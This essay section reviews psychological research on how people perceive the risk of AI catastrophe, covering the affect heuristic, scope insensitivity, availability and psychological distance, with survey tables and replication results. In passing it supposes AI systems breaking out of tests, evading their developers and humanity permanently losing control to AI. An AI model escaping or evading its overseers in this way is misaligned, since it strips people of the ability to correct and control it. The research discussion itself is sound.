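A related finding has not held up. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee proposed that people are less sensitive to probability when an outcome stirs their emotions. For example, a kiss from a film star should lose less of its appeal than cash does as the odds of winning it fall. FORRT's replication database lists one attempt to repeat the study, by a large project called Many Labs 2, which found a tiny difference in the opposite direction. The replication tested attractive prizes rather than frightening outcomes, so fear may still have the effect that Sunstein describes, but the general claim that strong emotion makes people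 less sensitive to probability now looks doubtful.

Probability neglect would matter a good deal for AI, because someone frightened enough would be about as worried by a 1% chance of catastrophe as by a 10% chance, and forecasts in that range would not change how they felt. But the law students were judging risks as small as one in a million, and few people have any sense of what that means or what avoiding it is worth. The students might have ignored a tenfold change in a risk that small and still cared about the difference between 1% and 10%.

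### What 1,100 Germans thought of 71 AI futures

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence on AI itself. The researchers wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do or be within ten years, from driving cars to destroying humanity. Each person in a representative sample of 1,100 Germans rated 15 random statements. They rated how likely each one was to come true, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether it was positive or negative overall, which the researchers treat as its value. The researchers converted the six-point scales to run from −100 to +100.

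| In ten years, AI… | Expected | Risk | Benefit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 67.7 | 68.4 | −27.0 | −66.1 |
| is beyond human control | 18.1 | 57.2 | −23.8 | −45.8 |
| destroys humanity | −19.8 | 42.3 | −29.4 | −43.4 |
| independently writes news | 55.5 | 50.3 | −4.3 | −23.2 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | 47.0 | 20.9 | 32.3 | 16.0 |
| improves our health | 19.7 | 5.2 | 31.1 | 23.8 |

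Average risk and average benefit were again inversely related across the 71 statements, with a correlation of −0.52. Value had a correlation of −0.80 with risk and 0.90 with benefit, and the two together accounted for about 96% of the differences in value between statements. Benefit counted for somewhat more than risk, as a statement ten points higher in benefit than another was about seven points higher in value, while one ten points higher in risk was about five points lower. The balance may vary between countries. In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, the same team gave the statements to 52 Germans and 60 Chinese people. Benefit had about twice the weight of risk among the Germans and roughly equal weight among the Chinese participants.

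A person without any feelings could have produced the same 96%, so it doesn't prove that feeling governs how people judge AI. Criminal misuse of AI really is more dangerous and less useful than AI that improves health, so a calm assessor would also rate it higher for risk and lower for benefit. Brauner and colleagues calculate value from risk and benefit, as if people added up the good and bad points and then formed an overall view. According to the affect heuristic, people form the overall view first and their ratings follow from it. Either order would give the same correlations, so they can't show which judgment came first. The 96% also describes averages of about 230 people per statement, which hide most of the differences between individuals, as Sjöberg complained about the older studies.

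Comparing people rather than statements removes part of the problem, since everyone rated a broadly similar mix of statements. People who on average saw more risk in their 15 statements also saw less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64. The affect heuristic predicts this, but we'd also expect it if some people have concluded, for good reasons or bad, that AI will do more harm than good.

Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020), in *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, argue that people usually judge first whether AI threatens them, and become afraid only if they decide that it does. Their example is someone whose loan application is in the hands of an AI system. The applicant works out whether the system might refuse the loan, and is frightened by that possibility rather than by the computer itself. In their survey of 891 Germans, people who perceived more threat reported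 more fear, but a survey taken at one moment cannot show which came first. Their account is more convincing for a loan, where the applicant knows what refusal would mean, than for extinction, where most people have little to go on except a general impression.

How likely people thought a statement was had almost no relationship to its value (a correlation of 0.05). Feelings about AI could still affect judged probability, because the list mixed good outcomes with bad ones. Someone who dislikes AI might think it more likely to destroy humanity and less likely to improve anyone's health, and the two effects would cancel out in an average. A better test would be to check whether people who dislike AI in general rate the statement about destroying humanity as more likely. The data are public, so anyone could do this.

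On average, participants rated AI destroying humanity as no riskier than AI writing the news, and they disliked it less than criminal misuse. These ratings make little sense if taken literally. Participants may have lowered their risk ratings because they doubted it would happen, as the average answer leaned slightly towards "will not happen". They may also have answered hastily. The median participant finished the whole questionnaire in under ten minutes, and Brauner and colleagues say that their method captures quick impressions rather than careful assessments. Either way, a single rating of "risk" is a poor measure of what people think about catastrophe.

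### Where the feeling might come from

Someone who uses a chatbot every day will probably come to like it, and if they judge risk by their feelings (the affect heuristic), they will think AI is less dangerous. The German survey offers only indirect evidence for this. People who said they understood AI and could work with it saw slightly less risk (a correlation of −0.18) and more benefit (0.27). The correlation with risk accounts for about 3% of the variation in how risky people think AI is. Even that may not be an effect of experience, because people who already think AI is safe have more reason to learn about it.

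Trust in whoever manages a hazard could matter more. The text that described nuclear power as low-risk to the Oregon students was largely about good management, and it also made them think better of the technology's benefits. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* cites earlier German research in which people who trusted AI less saw more risk in it. Brauner and colleagues also asked what AI governance should focus on most, and 45% chose human control and supervision, while 13% chose transparency. A person who distrusts an AI company for good reason should put the risk higher, because the danger depends partly on whether the company will test its systems properly and tell the truth about the results. Trust leads to error when it rests on something irrelevant, such as a chief executive's manner in interviews.

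Kieslich and colleagues suggest that science fiction and the media influence what people imagine when they hear "artificial intelligence", and they cite a British survey in which a quarter of people equated AI with robots. It isn't clear whether such images make people judge AI to be more dangerous or less. A film about killer machines gives people a frightening image of a disaster that has never happened, which should increase dread, but it could also make the idea seem like entertainment. Someone who pictures an armed robot when they hear about AI catastrophe may feel some fear and still put the probability at zero.

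### Contented users and resentful artists

If people judge AI's danger by how they feel about it, as the affect heuristic predicts, they can err in either direction. A teacher who is delighted with the chatbot she uses to plan lessons may think AI safer than she otherwise would. An illustrator whose drawings were used without payment to train an image generator may think it more dangerous. Neither a good lesson plan nor lost income is much evidence of whether a future system could escape human control.

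The teacher's case is the more worrying one, because an AI system's usefulness and danger both come partly from its capability. The system needs capability to plan lessons well, and it would also need it to help make a pathogen or evade its developers. So as the chatbot gets better, she has more reason to take the danger seriously, but the affect heuristic tends to make her take it less seriously. She could reply that the chatbot does what she asks, which is some evidence that its makers can control it. That is a reasonable argument, at least about today's chatbots, but it differs from feeling that AI must be safe because she likes it.

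The illustrator may also have a good reason to worry, since a company that took her work without asking may be careless about other people's safety too. She could separate this reason from her resentment by imagining that a court orders the company to pay her in full. She would learn nothing new from the payment about how carefully the company tests its models, so if her estimate of the chance of catastrophe would still fall, resentment accounted for some of it.

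The size of such errors for AI catastrophe is hard to estimate, because none of these researchers changed people's feelings about AI and then asked them about extinction. The Oregon design could be adapted to do this by having one group read about AI's uses in medicine and another about artists' lost income. Neither text would mention weapons or loss of control. Before and after reading, everyone would state the probability of an AI catastrophe and how much they worry about it. If worry changed but probability didn't, people's feelings would be changing independently of their estimates, as Loewenstein and colleagues think they often do. If the probabilities changed too, the affect heuristic would extend to AI catastrophe. The effects might well be small, since even in the original experiment, a text about nuclear power's safety raised the rating of its benefits by less than one point out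 of ten.

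## Why does feeling not grow with the number of lives at stake?

An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would be ten times as deadly as one that killed a tenth of humanity, but few people would feel ten times as bad about it. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity, the tendency to value or feel a harm much the same however many victims it has. Dread may make an AI catastrophe feel worse than other hazards, but if feeling barely responds to numbers, the difference will be smaller than the death toll would suggest.

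In the standard example, a 1993 study, three groups of people read that migrating birds were drowning in uncovered oil ponds and said how much extra tax they would pay for nets to protect them. The groups would pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Eliezer Yudkowsky, best known for his warnings about advanced AI, used this result to argue that people underrate threats to humanity (Yudkowsky, 2008, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*).

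A limited budget explains part of the pattern, since a person who would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds can't be expected to pay $8,000 to save 200,000. But most people could have paid more than $88. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues suggested that readers picture one exhausted bird with oil-soaked feathers, and that their feeling about that image largely determines what they will pay. Others think that people are paying for the satisfaction of having done some good, or that they have a fixed sum in mind for "the environment".

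People also respond weakly to numbers when human lives are at stake. In another study that Yudkowsky cites, people would pay $3.78 to avoid a small risk of death from chlorinated drinking water, and $15.23 to avoid a risk about 600 times larger. On average, they would pay roughly 65% more for each tenfold increase in risk.

### Psychic numbing

Paul Slovic, whose work on dread shaped the psychometric paradigm, compares our response to deaths with our senses. A candle brightens a dark room but makes no visible difference in sunlight, because we notice relative changes more than absolute ones. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, propose that large death tolls numb us in the same way. Psychologists often describe this kind of response with a power function:

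felt size = k × deaths^b

Here k is a constant that sets the units. If b is 1, feeling is proportional to the number of deaths. If b is between 0 and 1, the curve flattens, so each extra death adds less than the one before. In an earlier experiment, people's judgments of the death tolls of wars gave a b of 0.32. At that value, a war with nine times as many deaths seems about twice as large. (The article's figure of "about three times" would need a b of 0.5.) The table shows what the two curves imply for larger disasters, with each curve set to 1 at a million deaths.

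| Deaths | Proportional (b = 1) | Flattening (b = 0.32) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 1 |
| 800 million | 800 | 8.5 |
| 6.4 billion | 6,400 | 16.5 |
| 8 billion | 8,000 | 17.7 |

On the flattening curve, saving the same number of lives feels less valuable in a bigger disaster. Cutting a death toll from 2,000 to 1,000 would feel about 18 times as valuable as cutting it from 99,000 to 98,000, though both save a thousand people. But the curve depends heavily on how people see the numbers. When the researchers presented the same war deaths as deaths per day, b rose to 0.99, making the response almost exactly proportional to the number of deaths.

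Slovic also suggests that feeling may eventually decline as the number of lives grows, so that people feel less for many people than for a single person they can picture. His essay on genocide, *If I look at the mass I will never act*, argues that statistics of mass murder fail to stir the emotions that lead people to act. He concludes that we need moral argument and international law to make up for this lack of feeling.

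Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues tested numbing by asking 54 students to imagine they were officials in a small country, choosing between aid programmes. Two of the programmes would each save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 and the other in a camp of 250,000. Students compared each of these with a transport or employment programme. On a scale from −6 to +6, they gave the small-camp programme an average of 0.45 and the large-camp programme −0.20. When asked directly, 44% said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp, 14% preferred the larger and 42% had no preference. Few students mentioned reasons that could justify choosing the smaller camp, such as a lower risk of reinfection.

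This result has not replicated well. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues repeated the work in *Numbing or sensitization?*, and FORRT records the outcome as mixed. Three attempts to replicate the refugee-camp experiment found the opposite effect, in which people valued the rescue more when more lives were at risk. The table above therefore illustrates a hypothesis about feeling and is not a sound basis for predicting how people will react to a particular disaster.

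People may respond more to scale when they can compare two death tolls. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median answer was 20%. Another group first answered the same question about a risk to everyone in a city of one million, and their median for extinction was 9.5%. The comparison roughly halved the threshold, but it did not make people favour preventing extinction over issues such as healthcare. Even 9.5% is a very high threshold, since a 9.5% chance of losing eight billion people amounts to 760 million expected deaths.

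### Is extinction worse than near-extinction?

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than that between peace and the first war, because only extinction rules out recovery. He expected most people to disagree. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested this prediction with three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that immediately kills 100%. They used 80% instead of 99% to make recovery more plausible.

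Participants first ranked the outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst then said which difference in badness was greater. The researchers counted participants as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the difference between 80% and 100%. Only 50 of the 213 Britons who reached this question in the basic version chose it.

Other groups saw different versions. In one, the catastrophe killed zebras, and in another it made people sterile instead of killing them. The researchers expected both changes to weaken people's focus on the victims' suffering. A third version reminded people that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its members and have a long future, while extinction would leave no future. In the last, survivors would have a very long future without war, crime or depression. These are the shares of each group that found extinction uniquely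 bad.

| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| Very long, happy future | 77% | 67% |

All the increases were statistically significant except the one for sterility among Americans. Among Oxford students, the share who found extinction uniquely bad rose from 37% in the basic version to 77% when the future was very long and happy. The researchers also recruited people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Of the 28 who reached the question in the basic version, 24 found extinction uniquely bad.

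These results can be explained without numbing. A catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity takes 6.4 billion lives, and extinction takes another 1.6 billion. Someone whose feelings tracked the death toll perfectly would therefore see a greater difference between no catastrophe and 80% dead than between 80% dead and extinction. To find extinction uniquely bad, people have to count something besides the deaths, such as the generations who would never be born or the loss of everything humanity has made.

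The reminder's effect suggests that many people hadn't thought about this, though it may also have hinted at the answer the researchers were looking for. Half of the Britons and most of the Americans who read it still thought the first difference was greater. They weren't necessarily mistaken, because it is an open question in ethics whether it is bad that possible people never come to exist. When the researchers asked 183 other Americans whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.45 out of 7, close to the midpoint. In a blog post about the study, Schubert (2019) describes people's views on how bad extinction is as relatively unstable, partly because most of them haven't thought much about it.

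Focusing on immediate deaths would mislead people even more about an AI catastrophe that killed nobody. If humanity survived but permanently lost control to AI systems, most of the harm might be the loss of choices for later generations. People who judge disasters by their death tolls would hardly notice that harm.

### Nothing to remember

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut called the availability heuristic. More English words have R as their third letter than start with R, but most people think the opposite because "rope" is easier to recall than "park". A 1978 study found similar errors about causes of death. Disease killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, but participants thought the two killed equally many. A follow-up found that people overestimated the causes of death that two newspapers covered most.

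Nobody can recall an AI catastrophe, so the availability heuristic should make one seem unlikely. Yudkowsky makes this argument about extinction in general, citing research on floods. People on flood plains tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst they need to worry about. Dams can make this worse by preventing the small floods that would keep people cautious, so a large flood does more damage.

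AI accidents could have the same effect. If AI systems keep breaking out of tests without killing anyone, people may come to think that accidents won't get any worse. Slovic's account of signal events predicts the reverse, that people will see each accident as a sign of worse to come. Both could be right if the first accidents with an unfamiliar technology alarm people and later ones reassure them, but that is a guess.

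People have no memory of an AI catastrophe, so they rely partly on films to imagine one. Yudkowsky complains that journalists cite the *Terminator* films almost as if they were historical cases. But films about killer robots don't help people picture an engineered pandemic or a gradual loss of control.

The evidence that people underestimate extinction is weaker than this argument suggests. The median American in two surveys by Coleman and colleagues put the chance of extinction from any cause this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant said 15%. The median for 80 experts on extinction risk was 6%. But the answers depend on how the question is asked. An earlier study asked people when they expected humanity to go extinct, and only 3.1% gave a time within the next hundred years. Someone asked for a percentage might well say 5% without ever having thought of extinction as something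 that could happen.

### The tragedy of the uncommons

The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener uses numbing and missing precedent to help explain why societies neglect rare global disasters. He calls this neglect "the tragedy of the uncommons", in contrast to the "tragedy of the commons", in which people ruin a shared resource, such as a fishery, because each of them gains by taking more. Societies can learn from tragedies of the commons because they happen often. *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a summary by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk of a lecture Wiener gave in Cambridge, lists three causes of the neglect: the unavailability of examples, numbing in the face of mass death, and "underdeterrence". Underdeterrence means that the threat of a lawsuit does little to restrain a company if the disaster would leave no court to hear the case.

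Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, argues that regulators can usually adopt a rule, watch what happens and revise it. They can't do this with a catastrophe that ends civilisation, so he thinks the case for acting in advance is strongest for such risks. This reasoning doesn't depend on psychology, because even people whose feelings grew in proportion to the number of deaths could not learn from an event that killed them all. Wiener adds that precautions can create catastrophic risks of their own, which regulators also have to weigh.

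Researchers have tested the psychological parts separately, and the evidence is strong for availability in judgments of ordinary causes of death but mixed for numbing. Wiener also predicts that rare catastrophes will frighten experts more than the public, the reverse of the pattern for nuclear power. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, experts gave a higher probability than the public to an AI disaster that kills at least 50 people, which fits his prediction. But the median probabilities for extinction from all causes were almost the same, at 5% for Americans and 6% for experts. If experts are more concerned about extinction, they may differ from the public mainly in how much they think a 5% chance should matter.

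### Do people avoid messages about death?

Another explanation is that people don't want to think about dying. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to AI in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, using terror management theory. The theory holds that people reminded of their own death protect themselves from anxiety by clinging to their culture's values and their existing worldview. The researchers therefore expect most people to notice a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" but soon dismiss it.

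Large replications have cast doubt on terror management theory. In *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019), 21 American laboratories repeated one of the theory's classic experiments with more than 2,200 people. Some participants reflected on their own death, and then everyone judged the writers of a pro-American and an anti-American essay. The theory predicts that thinking about death will strengthen the preference for the pro-American writer. Thinking about death had little or no effect, even in laboratories that followed detailed advice from the theory's proponents. The average difference was 0.07 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero, whereas a review of earlier studies had put the typical effect at about 0.8.

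The experiment ran from September 2016 to May 2017, around Donald Trump's first election. One of the original researchers had said they would not run it at such a time. But *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports further failures in studies of 101 people in Norway and 784 in the United States.

The weaker claim that reminders of death bring death to mind has survived, but the effect is small. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, combined results from 3,447 students in 11 countries, who wrote about either their own death or dental pain. Many of them then filled in word fragments such as COFF_ _, which can become "coffin" or "coffee". Those who had written about death produced an average of 0.17 more death-related words, out of a possible six. The effect was strongest straight after the writing task, although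 many terror management theorists had expected people to suppress thoughts of death at first.

None of these experiments measured whether people turn away from warnings about AI, so Trippenbach and colleagues could still be right that they do, but the theory gives us little reason to expect it. Trippenbach and colleagues also mention *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, which points to a different explanation. The film changed public opinion, though it must have reminded viewers of death. They attribute its success to memories of Hiroshima and of the bombed cities of the Second World War. If that is right, warnings about AI are less effective because people remember no comparable disaster, and fear of death may have little to do with it. Extinction was the worst-performing theme in their own message test, which fits either explanation.

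### How numbing can offset dread

Dread depends mostly on what a disaster is like, while numbing depends on how many people it kills. Their combined effect therefore varies with the hazard someone compares AI to.

Suppose that dread makes any given death toll feel three times as bad to Joel when AI causes it, and that his feelings otherwise follow the flattening curve, with b at 0.32. He compares an AI catastrophe that kills 800 million people with a flood that kills 10,000. The catastrophe kills 80,000 times as many people, but even with dread tripling his response, it feels only about 110 times as bad to him, which is far too little for the difference in scale.

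Now Joel compares the same AI catastrophe with a pandemic that also kills 800 million. The death tolls are equal, so numbing affects both equally, and the AI catastrophe feels three times as bad. But Joel remembers Covid-19 and has no memory of an AI disaster, which could reduce or reverse that difference. All the numbers except the exponent are invented, and no one has measured how dread and numbing combine. Still, the example shows how the same person could give AI too much weight compared with a pandemic and too little compared with a flood.

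## Does AI catastrophe seem far away, and does that reduce worry?

Even a disaster that would kill everyone can seem unimportant if it feels remote. Psychologists call this remoteness psychological distance and distinguish four kinds. An event can seem distant in time, in space, in social relation (it happens to people unlike you) or in likelihood (it probably won't happen). If an AI catastrophe seems distant in several of these ways, that might explain why someone can accept that it could happen without worrying about it. The obvious remedy would be to make it feel closer.

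Much of the research on distance starts from construal level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed. According to the theory, people think about distant things more abstractly than near ones. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, you think about celebrating the couple's love, but the day before, you think about what to wear and how to get from your hotel to the ceremony.

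In a classic 1998 experiment, Liberman and Trope showed 32 people a list of 19 everyday activities, with a concrete and an abstract description of each. "Locking a door", for example, could be "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". People who imagined doing the activities next year chose the abstract description more often than people who imagined doing them tomorrow. The difference was 0.92 standard deviations, which is very large for an experiment of this kind.

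The idea that people would do more about AI if the danger felt closer depends on three claims: that distant events seem abstract, that abstract events worry people less, and that making an event seem near leads people to act. The 1998 experiment tested only the first.

According to *“Proximising” climate change reconsidered*, construal level theory predicts that nearness will change how people decide, not how willing they are to act. In the paper's two experiments, people relied more on their scepticism when judging the risks of climate change if they considered it from a distance, and more on their fear if they considered it close up. If the same is true of AI risk, making a catastrophe feel near might have a large effect on someone who is already frightened of AI and almost none on someone who isn't.

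### Testing the theory in 78 laboratories

Calderon and colleagues tested the first claim on 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. Each person took part in one of four experiments and chose between concrete and abstract descriptions like those in the 1998 study. A positive effect means people chose abstract descriptions more often when the event was distant, as the theory predicts.

| Distance | Near version | Distant version | Effect (standard deviations) |
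|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow | Next year | 0.08 |
| Space | A new flat just outside your city | A new flat outside a faraway city | 0.04 |
| Social | A person much like you | A person unlike you | −0.27 |
| Likelihood | A friend has a 95% chance of moving house | A friend has a 5% chance of moving house | 0.03 |

Only the experiment on time produced an effect in the predicted direction that was distinguishable from zero. On average, people thinking of next year chose 0.32 more abstract descriptions out of 19. A researcher would need almost 5,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, but the median earlier experiment had 70. The social result was the opposite of the prediction because the abstract descriptions also sound nicer, and people chose kinder descriptions for those who resembled them. When Calderon and colleagues allowed for this, the effect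 disappeared.

Participants rated the distant versions as much further away than the near ones, by 0.98 to 1.98 standard deviations, which weakens the objection that the experiments did not create enough distance. A defender of the theory could more plausibly criticize the questionnaire, which measures only one part of what the theory means by abstraction: whether people think about why they do something or how they do it. Still, the questionnaire can detect differences in that kind of thinking. When researchers told people directly to think in abstract or concrete terms, their answers differed by 1.42 standard deviations.

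People do feel distance, but it hardly changes how abstractly they think, at least about locking doors and painting rooms. Calderon and colleagues did not test whether distance changes worry or behaviour, but they ask how such a tiny change in abstraction could have produced the sizeable effects on both that earlier studies reported. Distance might work in some other way, or the earlier effects might be exaggerated. We therefore need direct evidence, not just construal level theory, to conclude that AI catastrophe worries people less because it seems far off.

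### The evidence from climate change

Researchers have studied distance most thoroughly for climate change, which, like AI, could cause large harms at uncertain dates. *Climate Change From a Distance* cites several studies in which people who saw climate change as more distant were less concerned about it. But people may describe climate change as distant because they aren't concerned about it, so these findings don't show that distance reduces concern.

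Most people also don't think climate change is far away. Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023), in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, reviewed opinion polls, some of which covered more than 100,000 people in 121 countries. More than half of those polled thought climate change was already happening or would happen soon, and that it would affect their own area. The review also found little sign that seeing climate change as distant keeps people from acting. *Most people feel 'psychologically close' to climate change, find researchers* (2023) reports that only 9 of 26 studies found the expected link between distance and climate action, and in some, people who saw the effects as distant wanted to do more. Of 30 experiments that tried to make climate change feel closer, 25 failed to show that this increased action.

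Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) reported slightly more encouraging results in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, an experiment comparing 11 ways of changing people's minds or behaviour among 59,440 people in 63 countries. Making climate change feel closer strengthened people's beliefs about it more than any other method, but only by 2.3%. None of the methods increased the more effortful behaviour the researchers measured.

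The best evidence that nearness can change behaviour comes from a study of wildfire preparation. *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* (Nobel and Hiscox, 2025) reports an experiment in which an Australian bank emailed 12,985 homeowners in fire-prone areas about protecting their property. Half the emails named the homeowner's suburb. Of the people who received those, 0.96% (62 people) clicked through to learn more, compared with 0.48% (31 people) of the others. Naming the suburb doubled the click rate, but about 99% of homeowners still didn't click. People also tend to notice the name of their own suburb, so nearness may not fully explain the difference.

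These results are easier to reconcile if making a threat feel near is more useful when people can act on it. A homeowner who realises that a fire could reach her street can clear her gutters that afternoon. Someone who realises that climate change is happening now has no equally obvious next step, and the next step is even less clear for someone who comes to feel that an AI catastrophe is close.

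Part of the confusion may come from how researchers choose and apply theories. Brügger (2020), in *Understanding the psychological distance of climate change*, argues that researchers have used construal level theory in ways that don't fit its original form, and that other theories are sometimes better suited to studying distance.

### How far away does AI catastrophe seem?

An AI catastrophe could affect everyone on Earth, including the reader and everyone the reader knows, so it should not seem spatially or socially distant. But it may still feel unrelated to one's own life. Trippenbach and colleagues point to the self-reference effect, the tendency to remember information better when it relates to oneself. Warnings about AI takeover may describe swarms of tiny machines taking people apart, or a superintelligence building structures that nobody understands. These scenarios are hard to relate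 to oneself, though Trippenbach and colleagues did not test whether that puts people off.

A Swedish survey provides some figures on how distant AI developments seem in time and likelihood. In *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) asked 1,026 people between June and October 2024 whether AI would lead to each of several developments and, if so, when. These are the percentages for four of these developments.

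| | Within 10 years | 11 to 20 years | Over 20 years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 57 | 21 | 4 | 17 |
| Major rise in unemployment | 28 | 11 | 2 | 59 |
| AI does all jobs as well as humans | 13 | 10 | 5 | 72 |
| Superintelligence beyond human control | 10 | 14 | 11 | 66 |

Uncontrollable superintelligence seems further off than the other developments. About a third of the people who expected it put it more than 20 years away, compared with about a twentieth of those who expected medical breakthroughs. But most respondents thought it would never come. For them it was distant in likelihood, which is hardly different from having a low judged probability. Someone who worries less about a thing because she thinks it won't happen may be wrong about the probability, but she isn't misled by distance.

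Americans seem to expect powerful AI soon. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which the median forecast was two years until artificial general intelligence and five years until sentient AI. In an earlier survey, reported in *High-level machine intelligence*, Americans gave a 50% chance that such intelligence would arrive by 2026, much earlier than experts forecast. *High-level machine intelligence* also cites a study in which the median non-expert put the 50% date at 2039 and the median AI expert put it at 2061.

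Differences in question wording may explain much of the contrast with Sweden. Fors Connolly and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, who gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, which is close to what the Swedes were asked, the researchers didn't put the chance at 50% until 2116. If wording can shift specialists' estimates by 69 years, we shouldn't read much into any single date from the public. People can also expect highly capable AI soon without expecting a catastrophe soon, because they may think it will be safe.

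### Why fast progress might look slow

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that AI catastrophe could also seem remote because people tend to underestimate exponential growth. Even highly educated people who know about this bias show it.

Suppose that AI's ability on some measure doubles every six months and becomes dangerous at 1,000 times today's level. It will reach that level in about five years. Someone who sees the first six months' improvement and expects the same amount to be added every six months will think the danger is about 500 years away. They would not soon notice the mistake, because after a year they would expect three times today's level and the true level would be four times.

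Trippenbach and colleagues think this bias makes scenarios of very rapid progress feel unrealistic and therefore easy to dismiss. Their example is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. They don't test the idea, and the surveys give it mixed support. If people routinely underestimated AI's growth, they should expect advanced AI later than experts do, but respondents to the American surveys expected it sooner. Most of them may simply have been guessing, though, and the bias might still affect people who try to work out how fast AI is improving. The bias also matters only if the danger grows with something that keeps doubling. AI's ability could level off, or better safety methods could reduce the danger as ability rises.

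### Longer windows and higher probabilities

In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, Elsey and Moss (2023) asked 2,444 American adults in April 2023 how likely AI was to cause human extinction within 10 years and within 50 years. They estimated that 9% of the public thought it at least moderately likely within 10 years and 22% within 50. They set time limits because an earlier YouGov poll had set none, so its respondents could have been thinking of the very distant future.

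It is tempting to take the jump from 9% to 22% as a sign that people push the danger into the future. But anyone with coherent beliefs has to give the longer period at least as high a probability, because an extinction within 10 years is also an extinction within 50:

chance within 50 years = chance within 10 years + chance between years 11 and 50

The last term can't be negative, and it is zero only for someone who thinks extinction is impossible in those forty years. Even a person who thinks the danger is constant should give a much higher figure for the longer period. If the chance is 5% in each decade, given that humanity has survived until then, the chance over five decades is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. This person might call 5% "slightly likely" and 23% "moderately likely" without believing the danger is growing.

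To find out whether people expect a catastrophe to come late, a survey would have to ask how likely they think it is in different periods. Suppose Marta puts the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, with only one percentage point of that in the next ten years. She has a good reason to feel calm this week, but less reason to want nothing done, because the right time to start preparing depends on how long the preparations take as well as on when the danger comes. If reliable ways of controlling AI would take 20 years to develop, work on them would have to start almost immediately to be ready for a catastrophe 25 years away.

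Elsey and Moss also asked how much people worried about AI in daily life, but that question was about AI's negative effects in general and specified no time frame. It can't show whether people worry more about a catastrophe they expect sooner.

### Does a nearer date raise worry?

The closest experiment on AI is about job loss. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions, with the date given as 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth read nothing about dates. In general, the earlier dates did not make people more concerned about losing jobs than the later ones did, or increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Reading any of the three forecasts made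 people somewhat more concerned about unemployment from technology but did not change the policies they wanted.

In UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about job loss, which runs against the idea that nearness raises worry. The researchers suggest that this forecast may have seemed more credible than claims of imminent disruption. That is plausible, since they ran the survey in March 2024, when 2026 was less than two years away. An early date may therefore make the danger seem nearer but also harder to believe, and these effects could cancel out. The experiment doesn't show what happens when people accept that a date is close, because participants barely changed their own forecasts of when jobs would go.

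People might need more than a date to feel that something is close. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, built a program that helps people write stories about their own lives in a possible future. Participants entered details about themselves, and a language model wrote an opening and suggested how the story might continue. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the story was about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. In another, with 894 people, it was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted everyday life. Other participants either read a ready-made story related to the topic or used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows how much larger the effects of the personal story were than those of each alternative, in standard deviations.

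| | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Felt closeness, compared with reading a story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Felt closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy support, compared with reading a story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy support, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The program made both problems feel closer by nearly the same amount, but it changed views on policy much more for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this because satellite security divides people less. But they measured policy views differently in the two experiments, so it's unclear how much of the difference is due to the topic. For science funding, policy views moved mainly among people who knew little about the subject.

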